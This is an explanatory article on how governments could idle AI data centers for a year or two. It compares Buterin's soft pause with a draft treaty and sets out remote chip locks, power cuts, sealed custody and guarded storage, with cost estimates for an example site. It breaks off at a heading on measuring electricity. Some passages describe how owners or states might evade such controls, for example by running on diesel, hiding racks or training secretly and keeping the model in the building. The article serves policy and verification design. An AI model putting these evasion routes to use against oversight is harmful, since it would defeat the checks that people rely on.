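# Idling AI data centers for a year or two: how it would be done and what it would cost

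## What would it mean to idle the world's AI data centers?

An AI data center is an industrial building full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence systems. Some proposals for slowing AI development would have governments switch off most of the world's large AI data centers for a year or two and then let them start again. No government has tried this. Idling here means stopping a data center's computing while keeping the equipment for later use. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, writes in *d/acc* (2025) that he wants the world to be able to cut its available computing by about 90 to 99 percent for one to two years.

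### Inside an AI data center

The most valuable machines in an AI data center are its accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. An accelerator does huge numbers of multiplications at once and keeps the data it is working on in fast memory beside the processor. Nvidia's H100, which researchers often use as a standard for comparing chips, draws 700 watts. That is about as much as an average American home, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each.

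Manufacturers mount accelerators in racks, steel cabinets that also hold ordinary processors and power converters. A current design puts 72 accelerators in one rack and connects them with links so fast that they behave almost like a single machine. Switches and fiber-optic cables join the racks into a larger network. Training a large model depends on that network, because the work is spread over thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results. Inference, which is running a finished model for users, needs much less traffic between chips.

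Almost all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat. Air cannot carry enough of it away from the densest racks, so pumps push liquid through plates that sit on the chips, and equipment outside the hall releases the heat. Power arrives through the site's own substation. If it fails, batteries cover the first moments, and diesel generators take over if the outage lasts longer.

A single company may own all of this and use the computing itself, but often several parties share the business. A property developer may own the land and the building and lease space to a second company, which owns the chips. The second company may rent the computing to a third, which trains models or sells access to them. Companies such as CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out accelerators, often bought with debt, are called neoclouds. Banks and bond investors lend against the building, the chips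 or the rental contracts, and a utility has its own agreement to supply power. An order to stop computing would reach one of these parties first, and the contracts among them would determine who bore the loss.

### The scale, and an example site

Developers now plan single sites that would draw several hundred megawatts. One in Genesee County, New York, would draw 500, according to WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). Sites that large are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find any site with more than 100,000 H100s' worth of computing from its footprint and power lines, and they think relatively few facilities house the vast majority of AI chips. If they are right, a government that wanted to idle most of those chips could start with a small number of sites.

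The total stock is harder to estimate. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) reports that outside estimates of the industry's resource use vary greatly because companies treat much of the relevant information as proprietary. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably reached China illegally. A pause would therefore have to begin with a count, and it could apply reliably only to registered sites, meaning data centers whose owners have declared their location and accelerators to a public authority.

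The later calculations use the same hypothetical site. It draws 1 gigawatt, twice as much as the Genesee County project, and cost $40 billion, including $28 billion for computing equipment. A rack of 72 accelerators draws roughly 130 kilowatts, and cooling and the building's other loads add about 22 percent, for a total of about 159 kilowatts per rack. One gigawatt can therefore supply about 6,300 racks.

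| Example site | Approximate figure |
|---|---|
| Power at full load | 1 gigawatt |
| Electricity over a year at full load | 8.8 terawatt-hours |
| Racks | 6,300 |
| Accelerators | 454,000 |
| Power drawn by the racks | 820 megawatts |
| Power for cooling and other loads | 180 megawatts |
| Computing equipment | $28 billion ($4.4 million a rack, $62,000 an accelerator) |
| Building, power and cooling plant | $12 billion |

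These are round numbers, and the rack count is sensitive to the overhead. With an overhead of 10 percent, the same gigawatt would power about 7,000 racks. The gap between the low and high ends of the smuggling estimate is 900,000 chips, enough to fill two example sites.

### Buterin's soft pause

Buterin proposed the soft pause in reply to critics concerned with AI safety. A year earlier, he had argued for speeding up defensive technologies, such as vaccines and secure software. The critics answered that human-level AI might be three years away, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) another three years after that. On that schedule, better defenses might come too late unless someone also slowed the dangerous work. Buterin's first choice for slowing it is legal liability for the harm that AI causes. He would support the soft pause if he became convinced that the world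 needed something stronger.

His proposal would cover industrial-scale hardware but not consumer devices. Each industrial chip would contain a component that shuts it down unless international bodies renew their authorization every week. One authorization would apply to all the chips, so nobody could keep a favored user's chips running while the rest were shut off. This matters to him because he expects governments to exempt their own militaries from any rule enforced only by law, and he considers militaries the most likely source of a catastrophe.

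He prefers a switch held in reserve to an immediate halt because of his view of technology in general. He believes that delaying progress does enormous harm, and that if the world tries to stand still, whoever cheats will get ahead. A pause therefore has to bring some benefit in return. He expects the benefit to be greatest at a critical moment, when near-superintelligent systems have begun to do things that risk catastrophe and people are alarmed enough to drop other work. A year in "wartime mode", he writes, can easily be worth a hundred years of complacency. Until that moment, he thinks, having the switch would do little harm to developers.

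He also distrusts concentrated power. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at 8 or 9 percent, but he took the prospect of a totalitarian world government equipped with AI seriously too. The limits of the soft pause reflect both fears. Governments that settled for 90 to 99 percent could avoid putting kill switches in laptops or forcing small countries to comply.

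Buterin's last argument is that limits on available computing power would stay useful longer than rules based on training cost. California's 2024 bill SB-1047 set its threshold at $100 million in training costs, but the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million. The amount of computing power available, by contrast, has mattered in every generation of AI so far. He still regards the pause as a stopgap, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today.

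Buterin does not say what his target of 90 to 99 percent is a share of. If he means all computing, including phones and laptops, a switch that reaches only industrial machines could achieve 99 percent only if those machines held at least that share. The figure makes better sense as a share of AI computing. The 1 to 10 percent that kept running would then be whatever the scheme failed to reach, such as small clusters and machines in countries that stayed out. Authorization is all or nothing, so no machines under the scheme could be chosen to keep running, and all 6,300 racks at the example site would stop.

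### Two designs that restrict training

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would start as soon as governments could agree on it, and it has no end date. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in a training run. The treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no approval. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would also restrict research that makes training more efficient.

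Most large data centers would stay open under this plan. Their owners would keep the chips and could continue serving existing models to customers while inspectors monitored how the chips were used. Inspectors would require chips to be off only where they could not verify that use. Review conferences would meet every three years, and the restrictions might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving the problem of controlling advanced AI.

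The plan relies on constant monitoring because a large site could complete a forbidden run quickly. Under Scher and colleagues' efficiency assumptions, the example site's 454,000 accelerators could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 37 minutes even if they were no faster than H100s, while sixteen H100s would need two years. An idle site needs less monitoring, since an inspector only has to confirm that nothing is running.

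The main disagreement between the treaty and the soft pause is whether it is safe to wait. Buterin would delay the pause until warning signs appear. Scher and colleagues argue against pausing later in general, because nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous and a halt has to come before someone trains such a system. After that, governments would have to control the running of models as well as their training, which is more intrusive. The soft pause stops inference too, so it could still do some good after a dangerous model existed, an advantage its critics might overlook. It would do less about copies on hardware outside the scheme.

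A second difference concerns research. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. Over two years it would fall to a ninth, almost offsetting a 90 percent cut in computing, though not a 99 percent one. This probably overstates the problem, because researchers need chips to test new methods and would have far fewer during a pause. Still, the trend suggests that a cut at the lower end of Buterin's range would be considerably less effective by its second year.

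*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a third design, the "Compute Pause Button", which would temporarily halt training above a threshold. It would combine limits built into hardware, a registry that follows chips from factory to user, and legal measures such as export controls and production quotas. Experts would revise the threshold as training became more efficient. Like the treaty, the design targets large training runs and does not require every accelerator to be shut down.

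### Four measures that share a name

News reports and campaigners use the word "pause" for measures that have very different effects on working machines. The most common in 2026 is a ban on new construction. On July 14 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed Executive Order No. 62, the first statewide moratorium of its kind. Under the order, the state's environmental agency must hold incomplete permit applications for data centers able to use 50 megawatts or more, with exemptions for sites that mainly serve manufacturing, research, education or medical care, according to National Law Review's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). The hold lasts until the state finishes an environmental review, which Hochul expects to take about a year. The order sets no fixed deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*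 (2026).

New York's legislature passed its own bill on June 4, pausing state permits for sites of 20 megawatts or more for one year, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Brookings counts at least 15 states that have considered a pause and at least 100 localities that have approved one. Maine's legislature voted to bar permits until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill because it made no exception for a project with strong local support. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national pause that would last until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation.

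None of the New York measures turns off a working accelerator. Hochul's order lets projects that already have their permits go ahead, according to Engadget's *New York enacts first US ban on data center construction*, and Brookings expects such moratoriums not to slow projects already under way. Supporters of the measures mostly worry about electricity bills, water and noise. Even a delay to unbuilt data centers drew objections. The technology industry group Tech:NYC called twelve months "far too long" and warned that investment would leave the state, and a plumbers' and pipefitters' union complained of lost jobs, as WXXI News reported.

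When a company chooses to pause training, it stops work on one or more models, usually for a short time, and can restart when it decides to. Its accelerators stay powered, and it can use them to serve customers or for other research. A legal limit on training, such as the one in the draft treaty, binds every developer in the countries that adopt it, but it can also leave nearly all the machines in commercial use.

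Idling a data center stops all of its computing, both training and inference. At the example site, researchers would lose access to computing, and so would a business that rented it to answer customers' questions. The owner's $28 billion of computing equipment would earn nothing.

### What the proposals count as costs

Buterin assesses only the cost of having the switch, which he considers small, and gives no estimate of the cost of using it. Even the cost of having it may not be small, because a lender who knows that the machines could be idled for two years has a reason to charge more from the day the switch exists.

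Scher and colleagues say more about the drawbacks of their treaty. They accept that it would give up useful AI capabilities, surrender America's technological lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they give no figures. A figure for their plan would understate the cost of a soft pause, because most chips would still be running under it. Their draft suggests that the United States might seize chips under eminent domain and compensate the owners, and that governments might buy chips outright or subsidize electricity to encourage owners to cooperate. Buterin's essay has no such provisions, although his pause would leave owners with far less income while it lasted.

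## How can the machines be switched off and kept off?

Governments could stop computing at a registered site by locking the chips remotely, cutting their power, sealing the machines in place, or moving them to guarded storage. A remote lock would be the quickest and the easiest to reverse, but today's AI chips have no lock that would stop a determined owner from using them. A pause that began in the next few years would therefore depend on electricians, inspectors and perhaps crews to remove the machines.

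### Remote locks

A remote lock is a mechanism in the hardware that stops a chip working unless it receives fresh authorization. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a design study for secure modules that would control AI chips, explains that a chip's owner decides what information reaches it and so could block an order to stop. If the chip instead needs a license that expires, an owner who blocks messages also blocks the renewal, and the chip stops working when the license runs out.

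The license is a short message that an authority signs digitally with a secret key. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key. Copying the public key out of the chip does not let anyone forge a signature. When the license expires, a security module blocks the chip or slows it drastically.

The weekly authorization in Buterin's soft pause would need signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. If any of them refused to sign, every chip under the scheme would stop when the current authorization expired, at most a week later. Ending the pause would also require all three signatures, so any one body could prevent a restart. Once all three signed, machines that still had power and cooling could be running again within hours. Buterin does not discuss accidents, but a cyberattack or a budget dispute at one of the bodies could stop most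 of the world's industrial AI computing without anyone deciding to pause it.

Under Buterin's proposal, the signatures would be device-independent, meaning that they would not name a particular chip, so one set could authorize every chip. Unlike the many software licenses that contain a serial number and work on only one machine, these signatures could be copied by any owner who lacked them from anyone who had them. A government that wanted to keep its military's chips running would need a valid set, and a leak of that set would unlock everyone else's chips too.

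The three bodies could still sign in secret and give the signatures to one favored user, who would have every reason to keep them private. To prevent this, Buterin suggests that the chips could optionally require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read. This option matters more than he suggests, because without it the scheme is all-or-nothing only while at least one signer refuses to make a private deal.

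Most other designs would license each chip separately. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a think-tank report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposes giving each chip a security module that requires an up-to-date license for that chip from the manufacturer or a regulator. This suits export controls, the report's main concern, because an authority could stop a smuggled chip without affecting the rest. It would also allow the military exemptions that Buterin wants to rule out. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes some schemes that need only one government's signature and others that need signatures from a majority or all of a group. If one were enough, any government in the group that opposed a pause could keep the chips running.

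Engineers call such schemes offline licensing, because the chip does not need a permanent internet connection. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that a regulator could deliver the license on physical media to a site with no outside network. In their version, each license allows a fixed number of operations, after which the chip stops. This works well against a single enormous training run but less well for a soft pause, since an owner could save unused operations and use them after the pause began. Licenses that expire weekly avoid this problem, but the chip then needs a clock that its owner cannot turn back. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists real-time clocks, tamper-proofing and a secure power source among the components that such mechanisms may use.

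### When the locks could be ready

CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough. Many of the necessary features already exist. Chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia can check that their software is genuine, and an iPhone uses similar features to refuse unauthorized applications. But manufacturers do not usually design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. A government evading a pause would have physical access to hundreds of thousands of chips.

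Nearly two years later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and still estimated that development would take two to five years. They assumed that a capable state would try to break the lock but would face serious consequences if caught. New chips might then take four more years to spread. Engineers could shorten this to one or two years by adding the mechanism to existing chips, if regulators already knew where the chips were. The whole effort would take three to seven years with retrofitting and six to nine without it, which could be too late on the six-year timetable of Buterin's critics.

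A weaker lock could arrive sooner. Al Ramiah and colleagues report that a firmware update, a change to the built-in software that controls the hardware, could add offline licensing to some existing chips within a year. Intel already sells processors with features that it can activate after delivery. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate the firmware version's resistance to tampering as low, and an owner could decline to install it. A firmware lock would be useful against a company that feared prosecution, but another government would have little reason to trust it.

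Legislators have so far concentrated on where chips are. The House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft US bill, would require the Secretary of Commerce to issue standards for "chip security mechanisms". The main mechanism under discussion is location verification, in which a chip responds to a signal from servers at known locations and the delay shows roughly how far the chip is from them. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports demonstrations of this on Nvidia H100s. Location verification can help an authority find a chip, but it doesn't stop the chip from computing.

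Supporters and critics disagree about whether the bill leads toward a remote lock. *The Chip Security Act*, from CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, says that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, so a manufacturer could still add one voluntarily. *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, points out that the bill would also direct the Commerce Department to assess further mechanisms, including ones that degrade or disable a chip. The two readings are compatible if the bill orders a study of such mechanisms without requiring them. Nvidia opposes kill switches altogether.

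By July 2026, Senate leaders planned to include the bill in the annual defense legislation, and a House committee had already advanced a version, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item from Senator Banks's office. Even if Congress passes the bill, it would not give anyone the power to switch off the example site.

The chips already in the racks would therefore need physical measures, as Scher and colleagues also conclude for their treaty.

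### Cutting the power

The owner's staff would normally carry out an orderly shutdown. They would stop accepting new work, save the state of each training run so it could resume later, and copy customers' data to storage that would survive the pause. Next they would shut down the software and cut power to the racks, leaving the cooling pumps running until the remaining heat had gone. Electricians would then open the breakers that feed each row and lock them open. A well-prepared site could probably finish in a day or two. Customers would need longer to rearrange their businesses, and in a worldwide pause they would have few other data centers to move to.

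A utility could disconnect the site from the grid much faster, but batteries and diesel generators would keep the computers running. Running the whole example site on diesel would take about 6 million liters a day, assuming 0.26 liters per kilowatt-hour. That is about 200 tanker deliveries a day at 30,000 liters each, which an owner could not hide or easily sustain. Running a tenth of the site would take only about 20 deliveries a day.

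The utility has even less control over a site with its own gas turbines, which draws fuel from a pipeline and may not need the grid at all. The gas supplier would have to close a valve too. Sudden disconnection also affects the grid, which is another reason to start with the breakers inside the building. The utility and the gas company are more useful as a second barrier once the racks are off.

Electricity meters are a cheap but coarse way to check that the machines stay off. Suppose lighting, security and climate control at an idle site draw 5 megawatts. A hundred racks in secret use would add 13 megawatts, and anyone watching the meter would notice. A single rack would add 0.13 megawatts, less than 3 percent, which could be mistaken for the effect of the weather on climate control.

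How much one missing rack matters depends on the purpose of the pause. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a rack of 72 accelerators could reach their treaty's training limit in a little over five months, even if its chips were no faster than H100s, so even one missing rack would matter under that treaty. Buterin's soft pause leaves 1 to 10 percent of computing running, so hundreds of racks could go missing worldwide without defeating its purpose.

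The shutdown is almost as easy to reverse as to carry out. Electricians unlock the breakers, and technicians test the cooling and power supplies, then restart the machines in batches. Whoever controls the building can do this at any time, with or without permission, so locked breakers alone keep the machines off only as long as the owner cooperates.

### Sealing the machines in place

Custody means that someone other than the owner controls the idle accelerators. In the simplest form, the accelerators stay in their racks and inspectors can tell whether anyone has used or moved them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has worked this way for decades. Its inspectors measure how much material a plant holds, then use seals and cameras so that they do not have to remeasure everything at each visit.

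Staff should count the accelerators before the power is cut, because they can read all 454,000 serial numbers electronically while the machines are running. Inspectors then compare the list with purchase records and open a sample of racks to make sure that nobody has falsified it. According to Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI*, manufacturers already give advanced chips unique numbers that are relatively hard to remove, and a registry could store each number with the chip's owner.

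After the shutdown, inspectors would put tamper-evident seals on the breakers, rack doors and hall entrances. Nobody can open and replace such a seal without leaving a trace, though it does little to keep people out. Cameras would cover the corridors and loading docks, and inspectors would return without warning.

Random checks alone would catch a large theft but could easily miss a small one. If an owner had emptied 63 of the 6,300 racks, or 1 percent, inspectors would need to open about 300 at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If the owner had emptied only ten, they would need to open about 1,600, and if only one, nearly all of them. Seals and cameras are worth their cost because they make most of these inspections unnecessary.

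Accelerators are easier to count than nuclear material because each is a separate item with its own number, whereas a plant that processes uranium in bulk can measure it only within a margin of error. But accelerators emit no radiation, so a radiation detector at the gate could not find one in a van, and inspectors would have to search vehicles instead. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles provides a precedent. It allowed inspectors to weigh vehicles leaving former missile plants, and to x-ray some of them, for thirteen years. Searches should be manageable at an idle data center, since few trucks have a reason to leave.

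Sealing every rack could require too many seals. Scher and colleagues cite IAEA totals of more than 23,000 seals, 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors worldwide. One seal on every rack of the example site would take 6,300, over a quarter of the agency's seals. Inspectors would do better to seal whole halls and their electrical supply. If each hall held 100 racks and needed ten seals, the site would need only 630.

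Inspectors would cost more than seals. Keeping four on site at all hours would take about 20 people, allowing for shifts and leave. At $150,000 each, they would cost $3 million a year, about 0.01% of what the computing equipment cost. For comparison, the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could start physical inspections immediately, and that giving inspectors more access can often make up for immature technology. This is persuasive for an idle site, where inspectors only have to confirm that nothing is running. They would still need the owner's cooperation, because somebody has to maintain the equipment during a long shutdown, and each maintenance visit means opening some seals and replacing them under supervision.

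### The custody rules in Article V

Article V of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is the most detailed published set of rules for holding chips in this way. It covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which a single rack at the example site exceeds. Each country would have 120 days from the treaty's start to find these clusters, list them, and bring them into facilities it has declared to an international technical body. It would keep a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and of the equipment that connects them, and update it at least every 90 days.

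Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for the technical body's approval, and inspectors could watch the transfer. Broken and surplus chips would count as working chips until the body certified their destruction. Nobody could destroy chips without supervision or salvage parts from them without permission. These rules would prevent an owner from reporting a thousand failed accelerators as scrap and selling them to someone outside the agreement.

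Smaller clusters might have to move into larger buildings, and their owners would use them remotely. The paper also considers a staged start, with ten days to declare sites above 100,000 H100s' worth of computing and another 30 days for those above 10,000. It favors a single deadline because stages would give governments more time to hide chips. For a soft pause, the staged version makes more sense because idling the biggest sites first would achieve most of the intended cut.

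Article VII, not Article V, requires chips to be off wherever nobody can verify their use. It also requires continual checks that they stay off. A soft pause could adopt both articles and apply Article VII to every registered site. It should not rely on the register alone, which is updated only every 90 days. A rack that disappeared just after one update could complete more than half of a banned training run before the next.

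### Moving the accelerators to a guarded store

A sealed site still has everything it needs to restart. If a government broke the seals and expelled the inspectors, it could have a working cluster again in days. Separating the accelerators from the power and cooling would lengthen that to months, which would give other countries time to respond.

The store could work like a customs warehouse, where importers still own their goods but cannot remove them until the authorities release them. The warehouse keeper posts a bond, a financial guarantee against losses. For accelerators, the national regulator and an international body could each hold a key. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger version, in which important equipment is kept in a third country that could confiscate it if the owner's government left the agreement. Few governments would accept that for their best machines.

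The calculation below roughly estimates the cost of emptying the example site, using assumed weights, times and prices rather than contractors' quotes. In a current 72-accelerator rack, the chips sit on 18 removable trays of four, so crews would take the trays and leave the racks. A technician has to disconnect each tray from the liquid cooling, drain it, scan it, pack it and seal the crate, which might take an hour and a half of labor per tray.

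| Item | Assumption | Result for the example site |
|---|---|---|
| Trays | 18 per rack | 113,400 |
| Weight | 30 kilograms per tray | 3,400 tonnes |
| Labor | 1.5 hours per tray at $100 an hour | 170,000 hours, $17 million |
| Packing | Ten trays per pallet, $1,000 per pallet | 11,340 pallets, $11 million |
| Transport | 26 pallets per truck, $5,000 per trip | 436 truckloads, $2 million |
| Storage space | Pallets four high, with aisles, $150 per square meter a year | 8,500 square meters, $1.3 million a year |
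| Guards | 40 people at $100,000 | $4 million a year |
| Insurance | 0.25 percent of $28 billion | $70 million a year |

Removal would cost about $31 million, and each year of storage about $75 million. Nearly everything would fit in a warehouse slightly larger than a soccer field. Reinstallation would probably take more care than removal, since technicians have to test every connection. If it took twice the labor, a two-year pause would cost around $220 million in total, less than 1 percent of the equipment's price.

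Insurance accounts for almost two-thirds of the total, and its price is the least certain assumption. An annual premium of 0.1 percent of the contents' value would cost $28 million, and one of 0.5 percent would cost $140 million. A single truckload would be worth up to $64 million. Private insurers might refuse to cover $28 billion in one building, and a government would then have to guarantee the contents or divide them among several storage sites.

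The estimate leaves out handling damage, which could easily exceed all the other costs. If crews ruined 1 percent of the trays, the loss would be about $280 million. That rate does not seem pessimistic, because crews would be working against a deadline on liquid-cooled equipment not designed for frequent moves.

Removal is also slow. A crew of 200 people working eight-hour days would need 106 working days to empty the site, which fits within Article V's 120 days only if they work through most weekends. Emptying ten such sites at once would take 2,000 trained people. Putting the machines back would take the same crew about 213 working days, so packing and unpacking would use up part of a two-year pause. For most sites, seals are a better choice. Removal makes more sense where other governments doubt that the host would keep its word, or where a site is too remote or too insecure to guard.

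### Would it be enough to remove the network?

A cheaper option is to remove only the parts that connect the accelerators. The reasoning here is based on the example site's design, not on a published finding. If the site linked its racks through a three-layer network of 144-port switches, it would need about 16,000 switches, and without them it could no longer work as one machine. Removing them would take perhaps a seventh of the effort of removing 113,400 trays, and crews would not have to touch the liquid cooling.

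The site would still contain 6,300 separate machines of 72 accelerators, each able to serve existing models to customers and to reach the treaty's training limit in a few months. To prevent that, crews would also have to remove the switches inside the racks. In a current design each machine has nine trays of switches, so crews would have to remove 56,700 trays across the site, which would eliminate much of the saving. The remaining groups of four accelerators could still run smaller models.

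Training methods are also becoming less dependent on fast connections. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind in which researchers trained large models to similar performance with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. An owner who wanted to cheat could buy replacement switches more easily than accelerators, because ordinary data centers use similar switches.

Removing the network therefore would not idle a site, but it could be a useful addition to seals. A government that broke the seals would need to obtain and install thousands of switches before it could train a large model. That would provide some of the delay that removing the machines would, without moving the most fragile and valuable equipment.

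### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

China has already ordered a large computing industry, Bitcoin mining, to switch off its machines, without taking custody of them. Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that compete to solve numerical puzzles for a reward in bitcoin. In May 2021 the central government called for a crackdown, and over the following weeks provincial authorities told mines to close. The Bitcoin network's total computing power, which can be estimated from its public records, fell by roughly half between May and early July.

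The owners still had their machines, and many sold them or shipped them abroad. The United States became the largest host, and Kazakhstan also took a large share. The ban removed mines from China, but the network's worldwide computing power dipped for only a few months and was back to its earlier level by around the end of the year.

Some of the mines had not left. Researchers at the University of Cambridge use the network addresses of miners' computers to estimate where the miners are. They found that China's share of mining fell from nearly half in the spring to zero in July and August, then returned to about a fifth by the autumn. The most likely explanation is that some miners had kept going, or soon restarted, behind foreign addresses. The estimates are rough because miners can hide their location in this way, but they suggest that an official report of zero is weak evidence that machines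 are off.

AI data centers would be harder to move or hide than mining computers, which are light, usually need only air cooling and a modest internet connection, and can run alone in a shed beside a power plant. The example site's racks need liquid cooling and a dense network. A coordinated pause would also leave owners fewer places to go than a ban in one country did. But accelerators are worth far more per kilogram than mining computers, and a country outside the pause could offer high prices for them. China's experience is good evidence that a government can stop most visible computing within weeks. It also suggests that a pause of a year or two requires controlling where the machines go from the day they shut down.

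| | Remote lock | Power cut | Sealing in place | Guarded store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | International signers | Owner's staff, with the utility and gas supplier as a second barrier | Inspectors, with the owner's staff | Removal crews under inspectors |
| Availability | Three to nine years for a secure version | Now | Now | Now |
| Time to take effect at the example site | Up to a week | A day or two | Days to weeks after the power cut | About 106 working days with 200 workers |
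| How others check it | Random inspection for tampering | Meters and site visits | Seals, cameras, serial numbers and surprise visits | Locked store, serial numbers and transfer records |
| Time to reverse | Hours, if machines still have power | Days | Days, after inspectors remove the seals | About 213 working days with 200 workers |
| Direct cost at the example site | Small per site once the chips carry locks | Small | About $3 million a year for inspectors | About $220 million over two years, before damage |
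| Main weakness | Current chips lack a secure lock | Whoever holds the building can restart | A government can expel the inspectors | Slow, with a high risk of damage |

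## Could some clusters stay on for permitted uses?

A government that had sealed its data centers could still let some of them run under supervision. Buterin's soft pause rules this out for every chip it covers, while the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues permits it. Supervised use would cost far less than a full shutdown, but most of the methods inspectors would rely on are still experimental.

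### The dispute over exemptions

Buterin opposes exemptions mainly because he expects militaries to get them. He thinks that if a shutdown were enforced only by law, governments would also exempt companies that work closely with their militaries, and one exemption could lead to another. He would rather limit everyone equally, and he criticizes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States win the AI race and then dictate how many machines China may run.

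A full shutdown is also easier to inspect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the measures in eight proposed agreements. It treats complete shutdown as the reliable last resort when monitoring leaves doubt, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point.

Supporters of exemptions argue first from cost. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that powering chips off would eliminate the economic benefits of inference and make restraint much more expensive. In the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues, including Barnett, describe continued use as a reason for countries to join.

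Which argument is stronger depends on when the pause begins. If it begins early, as the treaty's designers want, running existing models should do little harm. If it begins in the kind of emergency Buterin wants his switch for, running them could be the main hazard.

### How training differs from inference

A model is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, thousands of chips each process some examples and work out how the weights should change to improve the results. The chips exchange these corrections, update the weights and repeat the process about once a second. During inference, when the model answers users' requests, the weights stay fixed and the model produces each answer one token, or word fragment, at a time. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, according to Barnett, but a few can run it afterwards.

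An inspector can look for heavy traffic between chips, regular fluctuations in power draw, and computing time that the operator cannot account for.

### Limiting the network

Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones outside. The slow links could carry text, but the corrections exchanged in training would take too long to send. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see the operator's code.

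A rough calculation shows why limiting the network bandwidth between groups of chips could allow them to run AI models but make training large ones impractical. Suppose each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second and each token needs 200 bytes on the network, mostly for packaging. A group of 128 chips would then send out about 26 megabytes a second, and an inspector might allow 100 megabytes a second. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte. If the corrections exchanged at each training step were as large, each exchange would take nearly three hours at that limit, and a run of 100,000 steps would take 32 years.

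Newer training methods make the slow links less of an obstacle. Google DeepMind's researchers cut the bandwidth needed a hundredfold, and with that saving the same run would take about four months. A group could also train alone, without using the slow links. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 128 chips no faster than H100s could reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three months. Slow links would obstruct the largest runs, but inspectors would need other checks too.

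### Checking records and repeating computations

Scher and Thiergart also describe "compute accounting", in which the operator records every job and the inspector checks that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned run. The accounts at the example site would have to be very accurate, because the whole site could complete a run at the treaty's limit in 37 minutes. That is 2.6 percent of the site's computing in a day, but less than 0.1 percent of its computing in a month.

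To catch false entries, inspectors would pick jobs at random and repeat them on computers that both sides trusted. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of exposing an operator who misreported 0.1 percent of records. They contribute a design for a device that sits on every cable between a data center and the outside world and computes a short digital fingerprint of everything that passes through. An inspector could later demand the original data and check that it matched the fingerprint. They expect that a small team could develop a demonstration device in a few months.

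The device would make it hard to send out the results of secret work, but it would not directly prevent the work. During a temporary pause, an owner could secretly train a model and keep it in the building until the restrictions ended.

Repeating a computation can also give a different answer, because chips differ slightly in how they do arithmetic. *DiFR* (2025) cites a test in which 1,000 identical requests to one model produced 80 different outputs. The paper proposes fixing in advance the random numbers that the model uses to choose each token, which leaves the operator almost no freedom to alter the output. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) covers both inference and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). In its method, a customer repeats recorded blocks of the work and accepts small numerical differences.

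Checks that need less computation give weaker assurance. The method in *TensorCommitments* (2026) adds about a tenth of a second of work after each answer and had a detection rate of 96 percent in tests, but it does not prove that the whole computation was correct. These techniques could help confirm that a permitted cluster was running an approved model, but they are less useful for detecting jobs that the operator never declared.

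### Measuring electricity

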